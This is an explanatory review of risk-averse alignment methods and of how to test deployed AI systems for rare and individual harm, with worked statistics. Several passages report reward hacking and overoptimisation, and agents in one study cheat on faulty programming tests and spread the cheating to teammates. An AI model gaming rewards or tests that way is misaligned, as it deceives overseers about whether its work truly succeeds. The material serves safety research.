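
In the experiments, GPT-4 compared responses from two versions of Llama 3.2-3B to 100 unseen prompts. It judged the HC-RLHF version more helpful on 55 prompts and the Safe RLHF version more helpful on 30. On harmlessness the split was 46 to 29, and the rest were ties. With $\delta$ at 10%, none of 30 trials on a smaller model released an unsafe model. Thirty trials without a failure are just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 10%.

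The guarantee still applies only to average cost. A model that gives severely harmful responses 20% of the time, with the same costs of −6 and 20, has an average cost of −0.8. On 4,000 test responses, the 90% upper bound would be about −0.6, so this model would usually pass the final test. More test data would make the developer more certain about the average without revealing anything about the tail.

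### Training on the lowest-scoring responses

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) criticise Safe RLHF for letting good responses offset bad ones. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, they use a single reward model and train for CVaR, the average over the worst cases. The algorithm scores the model's responses to a batch of prompts. It first updates the model on the whole batch, so that the model also learns from good responses, then gradually narrows the selection to the lowest-scoring fraction $\alpha$.

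They trained GPT-2 to finish film reviews positively and online comments without toxicity. The table gives average scores on the most negative or toxic prompts; higher scores are better.

| Task | Fine-tuned on good examples | Standard RLHF | Risk-Averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −2.47 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Jigsaw comments | 0.53 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 1.15 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

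The scores for film reviews varied a good deal between training runs, with standard deviations of 0.37 for standard RLHF and 0.51 for the risk-averse version. In a single run with the larger GPT-J, the score rose from −1.51 to −1.11.

A higher score did not always mean a better text. One prompt was a review that called a film awful and its plot stupid, and broke off after "The acting". The risk-averse model continued with "was fantastic and I loved". This is positive, as the reward required, but it contradicts the rest of the review. The experiments also provide little evidence about helpfulness, because the models were only finishing texts.

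### Choosing the risk level after training

The right level of caution depends on the use. A medical chatbot might need a small $\alpha$, while a tool for writing fiction could use a larger one. Risk-Averse RLHF needs a new model for each level. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one model that takes $\alpha$ as an input. Its objective is

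$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(G(x,Y;\alpha)\big)\Big],$$

where $G$ is the reward minus the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and $Y$ is a response that the model generates for prompt $x$ at risk level $\alpha$.

At each training step, the algorithm draws prompts and risk levels at random and generates several responses for each pair. A second network predicts a target score for that prompt and level. Any shortfall below the target is multiplied by $1/\alpha$, as in the target-based formula for CVaR, and training improves the responses and the targets together. A small network adapts the language model to the risk level by mixing five sets of adjustments to the model's attention layers in proportions that depend on the level. These additions increase the number of parameters by about 1%.

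In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues trained Pythia-70M, a very small model, on five risk levels from 0.1 to 0.9, then tested it on levels in between. The table shows the CVaR of harmlessness scores on prompts from Safe RLHF. Higher values are better.

| Model | $\alpha=0.2$ | $\alpha=0.4$ | $\alpha=0.6$ | $\alpha=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with the risk level in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.17 | 1.46 | 1.63 |
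| Trained only at $\alpha=0.9$ | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Trained only at $\alpha=0.1$ | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| One risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |
| A separate model for each level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |

The single risk-conditioned model did almost as well as four separate models, but so did the model trained only at $\alpha=0.1$, at every level. On this task, a developer could therefore just use the most cautious model. An adjustable level is useful only if caution makes responses worse in some other way, such as less helpful, and these scores measure only harmlessness. The film-review task shows some sign of a trade-off. At $\alpha=0.8$, the risk-conditioned model scored 0.90 and the model trained at 0.1 scored 0.79, although the standard deviations were 0.20 and 0.25.

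Liu and colleagues acknowledge having no general rule for choosing $\alpha$. They also warn that someone could raise $\alpha$ to make the model less careful, and recommend limiting users to a range that the developer has tested.

### The worst responses or the worst-served users

Liu and colleagues' objective takes the CVaR of the responses to each prompt, then averages over prompts. They describe Risk-Averse RLHF the same way, but its algorithm ranks responses to different prompts together, a difference that matters when a model fails one kind of user.

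Suppose 5% of prompts come from people in crisis, and compare three models. The first scores 10 on ordinary prompts and −50 on every crisis prompt. The second has a 5% chance of scoring −50 on any prompt and otherwise scores 10. The third always scores 6. With $\alpha$ at 5%, a designer could apply CVaR in three ways:

| Model | Mean | CVaR for each prompt, then averaged | CVaR over all responses together | CVaR over each prompt's average |
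|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails people in crisis | 7 | 7 | −50 | −50 |
| Sometimes fails anyone | 7 | −50 | −50 | 7 |
| Always scores 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The first method ranks the model that always fails people in crisis above the one that always scores 6. That model's responses to any single prompt are all equally good or equally bad, so no prompt has a bad tail, and the final average hides the crisis prompts. Taking CVaR over each prompt's average instead misses disasters that could happen to anybody. Ranking all the responses together catches both failures in this example.

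It catches them only because 5% of the responses are disastrous. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If crisis prompts made up the same share of all prompts, the first model's CVaR over all responses would be 8.2, and it would again rank above the model that always scores 6. A smaller $\alpha$ would correct this, but training would need enough crisis prompts to learn from.

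Ranking different prompts together also requires scores that are comparable across prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues used classifiers that apply one scale of sentiment or toxicity to all texts. Scores from a reward model trained on comparisons have no common zero, so arbitrary differences between prompts can decide which prompts fall in the tail. These arbitrary differences don't affect how the first method ranks models.

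None of the three methods measures each user's outcomes over time. Someone who sends 50 prompts to the second model has a 92% chance of getting at least one disastrous response. To protect the worst-served users, a designer would have to combine the outcomes of each person's conversations before taking CVaR across people.

### Comparing whole distributions of cost

A designer can also require a new model to be at least as safe as an older one across the whole range of outcomes. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called RAD, which is based on first-order stochastic dominance. If each model's responses are ranked from least to most harmful, the new model's must be no more harmful than the older model's at any point in the ranking. Safer ordinary responses therefore can't make up for worse disasters.

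Many pairs of models fail this test in both directions, so RAD uses a substitute that training can increase gradually. If $Q(q)$ is the cost at quantile $q$, it requires

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{old}}(q)-Q_{\text{new}}(q),\,0\big)\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa.$$

The weights $w(q)$ let the designer emphasise the highest-cost responses, and $\kappa$ is the required improvement. During training, RAD samples responses from both models, calculates their cost quantiles and updates the new model using a smooth approximation of the integral.

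The integral adds up improvements and counts deteriorations as zero, so a high value doesn't prove dominance. Suppose 98% of the old model's responses cost 0 and 2% cost 10. If the new model's costs are −12 and 30 respectively, its total improvement with equal weights is 0.98 × 12 ≈ 11.8. This satisfies $\kappa=10$, the value used in the experiments, even though the worst responses have become much worse.

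Putting all the weight on the most costly 5% reduces the problem. The improvement is then 0.6 × 12 = 7.2, which is below 10 but still positive, even though the average cost of the worst 5% has risen from 4 to 4.8. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge this gap and show that the true fall in weighted cost equals the improvements minus the deteriorations, so the guarantee holds in full only if the deteriorations are zero. They report that the deteriorations typically approach zero by the end of training. A developer can check this by calculating both terms for the finished model.

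They trained Qwen2.5-3B three times with each of seven weightings. The cost model judged safety on familiar kinds of prompts, and GPT-4o-mini compared responses to prompts from HarmBench, a set designed to provoke harmful responses. The table shows four of the weightings.

| Model | Safe responses | HarmBench wins against Safe RLHF | HarmBench losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 55% | 12% | 68% |
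| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% | 40% |
| RAD, one high quantile | 88% | 40% | 32% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | 29% | 25% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28% | 20% |

Five of the seven weightings produced more safe responses than Safe RLHF, and the two that didn't also varied most between runs. The CVaR version had the safest tail, but it had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF and lower helpfulness scores from the reward model. Exponential weights, which emphasise the tail while still counting the rest, improved safety and kept helpfulness about the same. Because RAD pools responses to all prompts, a group that makes up 0.15% of them would still have little influence under most of these weightings.

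### When the reward model is wrong

A risk measure is of little use if the reward model scores a dangerous answer highly, and reward hacking makes such mistakes more likely to matter. Researchers call it overoptimisation when the score keeps rising while true quality falls. A common defence is an ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores the developer combines.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a large reward model as a stand-in for people to measure true quality. They trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on comparisons it had labelled, and compared combining their scores by the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In some experiments they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between annotators.

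The researchers first generated up to 12,500 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest combined score. All three ways of combining scores (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) beat a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, but the mean still led to overoptimisation with noisy labels. When the researchers trained with PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation, but removed it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original model. With a single reward model, the drift penalty had to be 20 times as large, which made the final model noticeably worse.

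The rules can rank the same responses very differently. In the table, response 1 is the earlier example in which one of five reward models disagrees with the other four. The last row uses the entropic risk measure with risk aversion set to 1.

| Rule | Response 1: four score 2, one scores −6 | Response 2: four score 0.3, one scores 10 | Response 3: all five score 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.4 | 2.24 | 0.3 |
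| Median | 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Minimum | −6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Mean minus half the variance | −4.7 | −5.3 | 0.3 |
| Entropic | −4.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The mean ranks response 2 first because one reward model scored it much too high. The median removes the effect of that score, but it also removes the effect of the one low score that signals a problem with response 1. The minimum uses the lowest score each response received, even when that score is mistaken. The variance penalty lowers a response's score for unusually high ratings as well as unusually low ones, so response 2 ends up far below the lowest score that any reward model gave it.

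In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) explain how these rules are related. They imagine an opponent who can shift weight towards the lowest scores but is penalised for doing so. This gives the entropic measure of the ensemble's scores, with a risk aversion of $1/b$, where $b$ is the strength of the penalty. The measure approaches the mean as $b$ grows and the minimum as $b$ shrinks towards zero. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the measure equals the mean minus the variance divided by $2b$. That formula can fail badly when the scores are lopsided, as Response 2 shows. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the formula as the default for small ensembles, because the exact measure is sensitive to outliers. With only five models, though, the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%. The paper is theoretical and doesn't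 test which rule trains the best chatbot.

### Errors that every reward model shares

No rule for combining scores can correct a mistake that all the reward models make. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) investigated how much the members of an ensemble differ. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then turned each into five reward models, again with different seeds. For each task and model size, the 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. They disagreed much more about responses from a language model trained to get high scores, especially when the reward models came from different pretraining runs. On two of the tasks, reward models from different runs chose a different best response out of 16 more than half the time.

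Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles from a single run, and both beat individual reward models. Taking the minimum of the ensemble's scores worked less well than the other rules for combining them. But some flaws persisted with every ensemble. Models trained to write factual summaries made them too short, those trained to write high-quality summaries made them too long, and chatbots overused formulaic layouts.

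The arithmetic is simple. Suppose each reward model's error is the sum of a shared part with variance $\sigma_s^2$ and an independent part with variance $\sigma_e^2$. The average of $K$ models has an error variance of

$$\sigma_s^2+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{K}.$$

Adding reward models to an ensemble reduces only the independent part of their error, not the part they share. Disagreement between the models also comes only from the independent part, so if all five models overrate long answers equally, the ensemble appears certain despite the error. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a matching result for training, where a larger ensemble brings the language model closer to the one that the shared, biased reward would produce.

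*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) trains several small output layers on one shared language model and takes the minimum of their scores. Saving computing this way is risky, because Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that such closely related models will share many errors. Ensembles were still the most common way to estimate reward uncertainty in early 2026, according to *RewardUQ* (2026).

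Keeping the language model close to its starting point isn't always safe. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studied reasoning models that first learned from a fixed dataset and then trained on their own responses. More conservative training in the first stage led to more reward hacking in the second. A developer who uses both stages should check for reward hacking again after the second.

### Limiting the gain from a high score

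A designer can also transform each score so that very high scores add little. One option is $\ln\sigma(r-r_0)$, where $r_0$ is the score of an acceptable response and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. With $r_0=0$, scores of −4, 2 and 12 become about −4.02, −0.13 and 0. A model that scores 12 half the time and −4 otherwise has a mean score of 4, so it ranks above a model that always scores 2. After the transformation, its mean is about −2, and it ranks below the steady model, whose mean is about −0.13.

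The transformation also reduces the reward for exploiting some errors. If the reward model gives 12 to a response that deserves 2, the mistake adds only 0.13 to the transformed reward. But if it gives 2 to a response that deserves −4, the mistake adds 3.9, about two thirds of the original error of 6. The transformation therefore reduces the incentive to pursue very high scores but does little to correct for bad answers that the reward model scores as decent.

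*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) instead shrinks a reward when the model's predictions or the raters disagree. It uses a reciprocal factor and tests it with three simulated annotators. Such a factor requires care with negative scores, because halving a score of −6 for uncertainty gives −3, which makes a possible disaster look better.

### Training for the best of several attempts

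For some tasks a designer wants the opposite of all this. If a program can check a mathematical proof, the language model can make many attempts, and one success is enough. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 30% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. With one attempt per problem, the first model solves 50% and the second solves 30% on average. With eight attempts, the first still solves 50%, but the second solves 94% on average.

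*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) describes how this idea was extended from right-or-wrong answers to scores, with the model maximising the expected best score out of $k$ responses. This objective is a weighted average of quantiles, like the spectral risk measures, but its weights rise towards the best outcomes. With $k=8$, the best tenth of responses receives 57% of the weight and the worst half receives 0.4%, so the model can produce terrible responses half the time while barely lowering the objective.

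Training for pass@k also gives more weight to problems the model rarely solves. A small increase in the single-attempt success rate $p$ raises pass@k by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ times as much. For $k=8$, this factor is about 7.5 on a problem that the model solves 1% of the time and 0.06 on one that it solves half the time. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that the best policy for pass@k has the same form as the one for ordinary RLHF, with the penalty for drift divided by this factor. The model can therefore move further from its starting point on hard problems than on easy ones.

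Ordinary training improves a model's single attempts far more than it widens the range of problems the model can solve. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-1.7B on five benchmarks. GRPO is a standard reinforcement learning method for language models, and GGPO is the paper's own method.

| Attempts | Before training | GRPO | GGPO |
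|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.2% | 42.6% | 46.6% |
| 8 | 47.4% | 61.4% | 66.2% |
| 32 | 62.7% | 69.4% | 73.9% |

GRPO raised the success rate by 23 percentage points with one attempt but by only 7 with 32 attempts. GGPO did better than GRPO at every number of attempts, so improving success with one attempt doesn't always conflict with improving it with many.

*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that training for pass@k can make single attempts worse. This training puts extra weight on hard problems, and changes that help the model on those may hurt it on problems it already solves. Training directly for pass@k may also not be the best way to improve it. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the pass@k objectives for many values of $k$, and its method beat one that trained specifically for pass@16, including on pass@16.

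Whether a designer should reward the best attempt depends on how reliable the checker is. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, about half of the accepted answers will be wrong. A reward model is usually a much less reliable checker than a program that verifies proofs, and picking the highest-scoring of many responses favours those the reward model overrates.

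Failed attempts must also be harmless. Discarding a wrong proof does no harm, but an agent that works on real files can do damage before anyone checks the result. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of deleting something irreplaceable, the chance that at least one of eight attempts does so is 7.7%. A chatbot's user usually sees only the first response and has no checker, so a model that gives one brilliant answer and seven dangerous ones would be a very bad choice.

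## Checking a deployed system for rare and individual harm

Developers need to check a finished system separately, whatever objective they trained it for, because training rarely includes enough of the worst cases. Most published tests are poorly suited to this. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly on a pass or fail rate and 68% on isolated, single-turn exchanges. Developers cannot tell from either how likely one person is to be harmed over a year of use.

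A check for individual harm has five steps:

1. Choose the unit: a response, a conversation, a user or a complete agent run. The choice can change the result a lot, as with OpenAI's estimate for psychosis or mania, which was seven times as high per user as per message.
2. Fix the time span, such as one year of use or one season of trading.
3. Define ruin before looking at the results. It should be something the person or agent can't recover from, such as death, bankruptcy or the loss of someone's savings.
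4. Report the mean together with several quantiles, the average of the worst cases, the results for the worst-served groups, and each user's accumulated risk.
5. State how large a risk the test could have missed.

### From a failure rate to one person's risk

Suppose a chatbot has a million users who each have 1,000 conversations a year, and one conversation in 100,000 ends in serious harm. That is about 10,000 failures a year across a billion conversations. If every conversation carries the same risk, a user's chance of at least one failure is about 1% over one year and nearly 10% over ten. The same formula gives an agent's risk of ruin over many episodes.

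But the risk may fall on only some users. In the table, the expected number of failures stays at 10,000 and only the number of people at risk changes.

| Users at risk | Risk per conversation for them | Their chance of harm in a year | Users harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | about 9,950 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | about 9,500 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% | about 6,300 |
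| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | almost 100% | about 1,000 |

A developer that counts only conversations can't tell these cases apart. In every row, fewer than 1% of users are harmed, so a report that stopped at the 99th percentile of users would show no failures.

### What a clean test rules out

If each test fails with probability $p$, then $n$ independent tests all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

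$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 10,000 conversations without a failure, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion conversations. A chatbot with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would pass this test 90% of the time. It takes about 300,000 conversations without a failure to show that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000.

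The tests must also be independent and resemble real use. Generating 100 responses to each of 100 prompts produces 10,000 responses but tests only 100 prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 always triggers a harmful response, the test has a 90% chance of including no such prompt.

A developer could instead simulate 300 users with 1,000 conversations each. If none of them came to harm, the upper bound on a user's yearly risk would be 1%. This also takes 300,000 conversations, but it doesn't assume that one user's conversations are independent, so it could reveal harm that builds up over months.

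### Failures too rare to sample

Asking a model the same question many times can reveal failures that asking once would miss. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around their safety training. When Llama 3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but rose to 64%, so a difference between the two models appeared only after repeated sampling.

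Some of this increase could come from the automated judge that classified the answers. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of the requests.

To avoid generating so many answers, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, the same technique that makes rare winning streaks in the coin toss easier to study. They made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activations towards those typical of harmful answers. They then sampled from the unsafe version and corrected for the shift:

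$$\hat p=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(y_i\mid x)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(y_i\mid x)}\,h(y_i).$$

Here $h(y_i)$ is 1 if the judge labels answer $y_i$ harmful and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer once in 100 attempts and the original would give it once in a million, that answer counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure.

The estimate is most reliable when the unsafe version stays close to the original. The researchers therefore blended the two models' word probabilities and switched to the original alone after the first part of an answer. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the settings.

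The method generally matched estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000, 500 answers were enough, whereas 500 ordinary answers would have a 95% chance of containing no failure. However, the comparison left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary answers contained no failure, and nothing in the experiment confirms the published estimates below one in a billion. The method could also underestimate the risk if the unsafe version rarely fails in the ways the original does.

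Small changes in wording could greatly change the estimated chance of a harmful answer. Another language model reworded each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one question about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence of how the model will answer the next user who asks for the same thing in different words.

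### Extrapolating to deployment

A deployed model receives far more queries than any test contains, so its riskiest query will probably be riskier than any in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, provides a way to estimate how much riskier, using the pattern among the largest observed values.

For example, suppose that in a test of 10,000 queries, 100 have a risk of harm above 1 in 10,000, ten have a risk above 1 in 1,000, and one has a risk above 1 in 100. Each tenfold increase in risk makes a query ten times rarer. If the pattern continues, about one query in 100,000 has a risk above 10%, so a million queries will include about ten such queries, even though the test contained none.

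Angell and colleagues tested this kind of forecast on 7,725 rewritten requests, using 30% of them to predict the highest risks among the other 70%. The predictions were close. But the second set was only about twice as large as the first, and because the researchers split the rewrites at random, nearly every request in it was a rewording of one in the first. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that such forecasts would work for billions of queries on new subjects.

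Their method also requires access to the model's weights, so an outside auditor can't use it on most commercial models. They haven't yet applied it to reasoning models or multi-turn conversations, although they describe how to extend it to both.

### The worst prompts

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) measures how harm varies between prompts. Eleven models were given the same 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects. Three language models judged each response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information, with each score $h$ between 0 and 1. The total risk is the sum of $-\ln(1-h)$ over the four scores. A score of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the total and a score of 0.99 adds 4.6, so severe problems count heavily.

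The table shows four of the models. The last column is the share of each model's total risk score that comes from the worst 5% of prompts (about 45).

| Model | Mean risk score | Mean over the worst 5% of prompts | Share of total from the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 | 19% |

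The paper's main results don't support the abstract's claim that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a slightly lower mean risk than Gemini 1.5 Pro and a higher tail risk, but their tails differ by only 8%. Ranking the models by tail risk instead of mean risk swaps these two and leaves the other nine in the same positions.

The scores are more useful for showing where the remaining risk lies. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lowest-risk model, about 45 prompts account for more than half of the total score, so improving its responses to typical prompts would achieve little. The scores don't measure actual harm, though, and a model can get a low score by refusing to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the three judges, although the judges didn't know which model had written each response.

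Pooling prompts can also hide who would be harmed. *Safety for Whom?* (Han, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants for devices such as smart glasses with 2,902 harmful requests, each paired with a video from the user's point of view. Google's Gemma 4 E4B responded unsafely to 54% of them overall, but to 63% when the user was the person at risk and 51% when it was somebody else in view. Several other models were also less safe towards the user, though some showed no such gap.

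### Weighting results by real use

A test set usually contains many more dangerous requests than a chatbot receives in practice. Yu and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the share of dangerous requests that a model fails to refuse by the frequency of such requests in real conversations. For example, the older model Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. Based on how often such requests appear in a public collection of chatbot conversations, the model would fail to refuse about 11 self-harm requests and 69 hate or toxicity requests per million queries, a sixfold difference despite similar refusal rates.

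Ranking failures by frequency alone would put self-harm lower on the list, even though one bad answer about it can be much worse than an insult. A designer therefore also has to weight failures by severity. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

Yu and colleagues included severity when they estimated the potential harm from chatbots to American teenagers with mental health problems. They tested how chatbots respond to these teenagers, then combined the results with estimates of how many teenagers use each chatbot. In scenarios about suicide attempts, 12.5% of responses from both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 fell below the standard for a good response. The estimated monthly burden of potential harm was still about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol as for Claude Sonnet 5, because far more teenagers use ChatGPT.

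That figure could help a regulator decide where to look first, but it doesn't show which chatbot is safer for a teenager. Dividing the burden by the number of interactions gives about 0.34 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 5, which reverses their order. The estimates depend on rough assumptions about usage, and neither number measures actual harm.

### Long agent runs

For an agent that manages money, the natural unit to check is a complete run. In *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), 15 models each ran a simulated trading company ten times, starting with $80,000. The agents chose products, negotiated with suppliers, set prices and applied for permits. Across all models, 51% of runs lost money.

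| Model | Mean final net worth | Standard deviation | Runs that lost money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $188,488 | $66,641 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $168,867 | $47,185 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $164,204 | $34,141 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $93,946 | $36,729 | 6 of 10 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | $89,423 | $50,974 | 7 of 10 |

Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen 3.8 Max made a profit on average, but their median runs lost money. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a higher mean than Claude Fable 5, but its results varied about twice as much, so someone with only one company might prefer Claude Fable 5.

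Ten profitable runs are still weak evidence of safety. The exact upper bound on the chance of a loss is 26%, a little below the 30% from the $3/n$ approximation. All the runs also took place in the same simulated market, so they don't show how often a different market would ruin the agent.

In the football betting test by Grady and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost an average of 66% across five runs. Its best run gained 34%, but three runs lost everything, so its median result was a total loss. Grady and colleagues also simulated 50,000 new seasons for Claude Opus 4.6 by repeatedly drawing from the daily results of its five runs. About a third of these seasons made a profit. Resampling makes better use of a few runs, but it can't produce a kind of disaster that never occurred in them.

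Other business simulations handle failed runs in different ways. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models run online shops for a simulated year, five times each. Four models went bankrupt in some of their runs. The paper includes those runs in the mean, but it also plots every run and marks how many ended in bankruptcy. *RetailBench* (2026) reports only the run in which each language model's shop survived longest, which shows what a model can achieve but hides most failures. A model with an 80% chance of going bankrupt in each of five runs would still have a 67% chance of surviving at least one, and the paper would report a surviving run.

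Reporting only the mean has a similar effect. According to The Decoder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,218 in the original Vending-Bench, a 2025 simulation of a vending machine business, while a human made $844 in a single run. But in the worst runs, some models sold nothing. According to Epoch AI, the main score of the benchmark's successor, Vending-Bench 2, is again an average over five runs.

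### Failures that spread

The $3/n$ rule assumes that one failure doesn't make another more likely. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly when agents work together. The agents had to solve programming problems that came with a faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the rules. In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat.

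Rejecting cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw these cheats in the record then cheated too.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network had instructions to cheat in every round. The share of cheaters grew from 11% in the first round after these instructions to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was only 12% after three rounds.

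These results may not apply to every system. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task involved programming. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and whenever it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Still, anyone who tested the other models only one agent at a time would have badly underestimated the risk, so agents that share their work should be tested as a whole team.

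Dependence also reduces how much a large test can show. If $N$ agents work in groups of $m$, and the correlation between the failures of any two agents in a group is $\rho$, they provide about as much information as

$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent agents. With 12 groups of 256 and a correlation of 0.1, 3,072 agents count as only about 116. If none of them failed, the upper bound would be about 2.6% instead of 0.1%.

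Agents can also harm each other without copying. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) put eight companies in one market for 500 simulated days. Across 27 markets, 16 of the 216 companies went bankrupt and 145 finished worth less than they started. The study also measured the effect of replacing a simple rule-based manager with a language model. GPT-5.6 Sol earned its own company about $132,000 more than the rule-based manager, but lowered the combined result of all eight companies by about $90,000. GPT-6 Astra improved both its own company's result and the combined result. Testing one company at a time would have missed this difference between the models.

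### What gets in the way

Measuring accumulated risk means linking a person's conversations over months, and those conversations may contain some of the most private things the person has ever written. If a company deletes its records after 30 days, it can't see harm that takes a year to develop. It could keep only a running count of serious incidents for each user, but would then lose the details needed to understand what happened. It could also follow volunteers who agree to interviews, but this may miss the people at greatest risk, since someone who believes a chatbot is sending them secret messages may not volunteer for a study of it.

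Nobody can read a billion conversations, so checking relies on automated judges, and their errors are another difficulty. In the smart-glasses study, Han, Jeon and colleagues found that their judge agreed with human reviewers 93.8% of the time on whether a response was unsafe. This is good enough to compare models that fail half the time, but not to count rare failures. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, and a judge catches 90% of harmful conversations but wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. Out of a million conversations, it flags nine harmful ones and about 10,000 safe ones.

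People can review the flagged conversations, but it is harder to find harmful ones the judge missed. If reviewers check 10,000 unflagged conversations and find no harm, the rate of missed harm could still be 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the rate the developer is looking for. A better test is to mix in conversations that experts know are harmful and count how many the judge catches. These should include different languages and ways of expressing distress, because otherwise a group whose problems the judge doesn't recognise will look safe.

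Often, the developer doesn't know who is vulnerable. Yu and colleagues placed only five of the 210 benchmarks in a category that includes unequal harm to vulnerable people. Small groups are hard to study by random sampling. If a group makes up 0.1% of users, a developer must sample about 300,000 users to get 300 members. Even if none of those 300 were harmed, the upper bound on the group's rate of harm would be 1%. Simulated users can make up for the shortage, but only for vulnerabilities that somebody has thought of. A developer can also rank users by what happened to them and study the worst 1%. This requires no labels, but it finds people only after they have been harmed.

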